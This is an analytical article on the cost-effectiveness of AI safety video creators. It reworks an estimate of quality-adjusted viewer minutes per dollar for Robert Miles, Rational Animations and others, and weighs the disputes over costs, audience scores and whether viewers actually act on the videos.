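- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and people with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers, score higher.
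- Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how well the video conveys something important. The average Miles video scores 1. If two minutes of another video are worth one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is how far the message matches the evaluator's own aims, from −1 to 1.

If 100,000 people click on a ten-minute video and watch a third of it on average, they watch about 330,000 minutes in total. Multiplying by scores of 4, 0.5 and 1 gives 660,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $10,000, that is 66 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

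Abramovitch used creators' own viewing data when they sent it. For the rest, including Miles and Rational Animations, he used a script to collect the views and length of every video, and assumed that viewers watched 33% of each. A single rate is unlikely to fit every format. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, reported that viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts.

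Costs included unpaid work, valued at what the creator could earn elsewhere. Abramovitch subtracted income from advertising and sponsorship, because a channel that earns its own money needs less from donors.

For comparison, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* estimates that YouTube advertising buys about 8 viewer minutes per dollar, excluding the cost of making the advertisement. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar.

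The formula also treats every minute as equally valuable. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the hour-long video would produce more viewer minutes. Abramovitch replied that he would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. This implies that he valued a minute of the long video at roughly 55% to 65% of a minute of the short one. He still thought equal weights were close enough.

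### Robert Miles

Abramovitch assumed that Miles's channel had cost $1 million and produced 31.6 million viewer minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. Four days after the post appeared, Miles replied in the comments that his channel's total watch time was 773,130 hours. That is 46.4 million minutes, 47% more than the estimate. If the script had counted the right videos, viewers watched nearly half of each video on average, rather than a third.

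Miles also disputed the cost. If only the fund's $302,575 in grants is counted, his channel got 153 minutes per dollar, almost five times the original estimate.

Miles pointed out that most of his viewing time was on Computerphile, which the analysis had left out. He ran a modified version of Abramovitch's script on his AI videos there and found another 97.3 million minutes. Without the earliest videos, which he didn't think had resulted from funding, the figure was 74.8 million. Adding the minutes from his own channel gives 121.2 million, or about 400 per dollar.

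| Viewing time counted | Minutes per dollar at $1 million (with unpaid time) | At $399,575 (with the Lightspeed award) | At $302,575 (LTFF grants only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million: Abramovitch's estimate | 32 | 79 | 104 |
| 46.4 million: Miles's channel records | 46 | 116 | 153 |
| 121.2 million: with later Computerphile videos | 121 | 303 | 401 |
| 143.7 million: with all his AI videos on Computerphile | 144 | 360 | 475 |

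The Computerphile rows are the least certain. They again rely on the 33% assumption, and they leave out what Computerphile spent on filming and editing. Miles also included the early, self-funded videos on his own channel in both totals. However, the commenter calebp noted in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* that some of the fund's money paid for Miles's other projects, so the videos cost the fund less than $302,575.

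Whether to use $1 million or $302,575 depends on what a donor wants to know. The smaller sum shows how much viewing the fund's money has bought so far. Abramovitch wanted to measure all the resources that went into the videos, including time. Otherwise, he argued, creators could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves, though they would eventually need a salary.

Abramovitch's approach is probably the better guide for a donor deciding whether to fund Miles's next year. His figure of $100,000 a year is not far from Miles's 2023 grant of $121,575. The early videos cost donors little because Miles paid for them himself, which a new donor can't count on.

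Unrecorded Patreon income would affect these columns differently. If patrons had given Miles $1,000 a month for five years (an invented figure), adding that $60,000 to the fund's grants would reduce his channel's 153 minutes per dollar to 128. It would not change the $1 million, which already covers the full value of his time, whoever paid for it. If Abramovitch had treated patrons' payments as earned revenue, like advertising, he would have subtracted them from the $1 million, raising the 46 minutes per dollar to 49. He didn't say whether he considered patrons donors or customers.

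Abramovitch planned to update the entry once Miles replied, but *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* still listed the original $1 million and 31.6 million minutes in a copy that includes an October 2025 comment. No later ranking with corrected figures was found.

### Why Rational Animations came eighth

Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the ranking but came eighth in quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch attributed this mainly to its spending, about $4.4 million in his figures. It was also eighth before he applied quality scores.

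Rational Animations also ranks low when measured by views instead of minutes. Michael Dickens, another commenter, used the same data to calculate views per dollar for ten channels. Rational Animations came ninth with 5, which implies roughly 22 million views. Miles had 7, based on the $1 million cost. Based on the fund's grants alone, he would have had about 23, the same as The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast with substantial sponsorship income.

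Dickens also published scores that combined views and minutes. Working backwards from them gives Rational Animations roughly 25 to 30 viewer minutes per dollar, or about 110 to 130 million minutes in total. This estimate is rough because it relies on rounded numbers, but the total is about the same as Miles had with his later Computerphile videos, while Rational Animations received more than ten times as much in grants.

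Its count may be slightly too high, because the script covered every video on a channel and would have included the old Game of Life clip. But finished films keep attracting viewers at almost no extra cost. By August 2026 the channel had 34.2 million views, which would be nearly 8 per dollar if it had received no more money after September 2025. It almost certainly has received more, but no newer total is public.

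These are also averages over a channel's whole life, so they don't show what another $100,000 would buy, as Abramovitch acknowledged. A studio that has already trained its animators might do better than its average with new money, or it might do worse because it has used its best ideas.

### The argument over audience scores

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12 and Rational Animations' a score of 4. He had asked roughly 50 people who their favourite AI safety creator was, or which ones they watched, and said they all named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

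Trazzi thought the threefold gap was too large. He argued that Miles came to mind first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face, while Rational Animations is a team. Trazzi also asked how people naming Miles could show that Miles's audience was unusually valuable.

Abramovitch said he found the 50 by spending three days asking friendly-looking people at Mox, an events space in San Francisco, and at a gathering called Taco Tuesday. He also messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety. He accepted that this favoured San Francisco and people close to the field, but said many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile and were young people interested in science and technology, whom he especially wanted to reach. If anything, he thought 12 was too low.

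The survey is good evidence that Miles is well known among people close to the AI safety field. It is much weaker evidence about his average viewer, because it missed everyone who watched a video and did nothing more. Surveying a random sample of each channel's viewers would be a better test.

Miles also had an advantage in the fidelity score, which was 1 for him by definition and no more than 0.5 for any other channel. If their messages scored equally for alignment, a minute of Miles counted at least six times as much as a minute of Rational Animations. But Rational Animations also ranked eighth without the scores, so they can't explain its position.

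Trazzi had an interest in the result, since his own channels ranked poorly, but he found real errors. The analysis counted only about a tenth of his TikTok account's actual viewing time. It also listed about 17 million views for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, because it used views from the institute's whole channel. Trazzi counted roughly 1 million for the podcast.

They also disagreed about the cost of the TikTok account. Trazzi counted the four weeks that a grant had covered, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work, or $26,000. Trazzi accepted that figure for the sake of argument and still got 160 viewer minutes per dollar, compared with 18 in the original estimate. An error that large could move a channel several places, so small differences in rank mean little.

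Trazzi also objected that some podcasts had bought views through advertising. Abramovitch replied that the podcasts' costs already included the advertising, and that paying to distribute a good video could make sense. Chen agreed in principle but accepted that people reached by advertisements were probably less engaged.

### What AXRP would need

AXRP is hard to place in this ranking because its audience figures aren't public and most people probably listen without watching. Its largest known grant paid $2,489 an episode. At that rate, about 660 people would have to listen to all of a two-hour episode to match Abramovitch's original figure of 32 minutes per dollar for Miles. Matching 153 minutes per dollar would take about 3,200 people.

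AXRP might still deserve a high audience score. Chen listed three ways a video can be useful: introducing newcomers to a subject, persuading people to act, and informing people who already work in the field. Filan's long interviews with researchers mainly serve people who already know the field, and a few hundred such listeners could be a good audience for one episode.

### Watching and acting

Abramovitch wrote that donors are trying to buy thought or action, such as a career change, a protest or a letter to the government. Viewer minutes are only a stand-in for these. Trazzi compared two 2025 videos connected with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. The videos had very different results.

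The small YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video solely to persuade viewers to email their political representatives. The video led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views.

The other was Rational Animations' film about what happens if AI keeps getting smarter. It had about 1.4 million views by September 2025 but led to far fewer emails, according to Trazzi, who had spoken to people at ControlAI. The exact number isn't public. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one per 700 views. The film spends nearly all its time explaining the risk, and at the end asks viewers to visit ControlAI's website.

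ControlAI paid for at least part of the Rational Animations film. The script, published in *RA x ControlAI video*, thanks the group and tells viewers they can watch the film because of its support. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, worked on the script with one of the studio's writers. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that a single paid YouTube collaboration had brought ControlAI 1.6 million views. The newspaper didn't name the video, but it was probably this one. ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, so the collaboration brought it a far larger audience.

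No price was found for either video, so their emails per dollar can't be compared. There were also fewer senders than emails. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counted more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers from just over 30,000 people, or about five each. At that rate, the 2,000 emails would have come from fewer than 400 people, about one person for every 200 views. ControlAI has since raised its count to more than 195,000 messages but hasn't broken it down by video.

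Emails may not achieve much either. lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimated that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers had won the support of 5 to 10 parliamentarians. If the Siliconversations emails were equally persuasive, they would have won one or two. The estimate could be too favourable, because lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. Most of ControlAI's 125 supporters in British legislatures came from direct outreach by its staff.

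Strong appeals to act can also make viewers trust a channel less. A commenter on the Rational Animations film would have preferred general advice, in case viewers later felt that ControlAI had misled them. Rational Animations agreed that general advice would have aged better. Other commenters criticised the film for showing the universal approximation theorem. By this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate almost any function, but it doesn't follow that a trained network will perform well on new problems. Rational Animations later accepted most of this criticism, though the script's main author disagreed.

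An explainer may also have effects that take years to appear. Trazzi acknowledged that some of the film's much larger audience might go on to do useful work. Abramovitch thought people often needed one to three years of contact with such ideas before they changed careers, so counting emails soon after release would miss them. The three people who credited Miles with their careers are examples of this slower effect, but no one has published a count of others like them for Miles or Rational Animations.
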